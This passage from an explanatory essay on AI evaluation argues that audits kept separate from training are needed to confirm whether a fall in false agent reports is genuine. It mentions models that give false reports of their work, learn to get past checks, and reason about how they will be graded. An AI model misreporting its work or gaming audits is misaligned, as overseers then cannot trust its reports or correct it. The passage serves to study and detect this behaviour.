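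A second set of audits, whose results never influence the model's training, can help distinguish these explanations. If it still finds that 8% of reports are false, most of the apparent improvement was not real. The second set needs different evidence as well as different reports, because a model that has learned to get past one kind of check will probably get past it on new tasks too. For example, the training audits might compare an agent's report with its execution log, while the second set might involve opening the files and inspecting the work.

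Some developers and researchers already separate the two uses. Wang and colleagues scored 10% of training answers with their better measure without letting those scores affect the reward, and used judges from a different model family for their main comparison. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training. It also discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting.

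An audit outside training does not affect the model's reward, so it cannot deter the model that way. If the audit uncovers a serious fault, the developer will want to correct it with further training. Training on the result makes the audit part of training, so the developer needs a new audit to check whether the correction worked.
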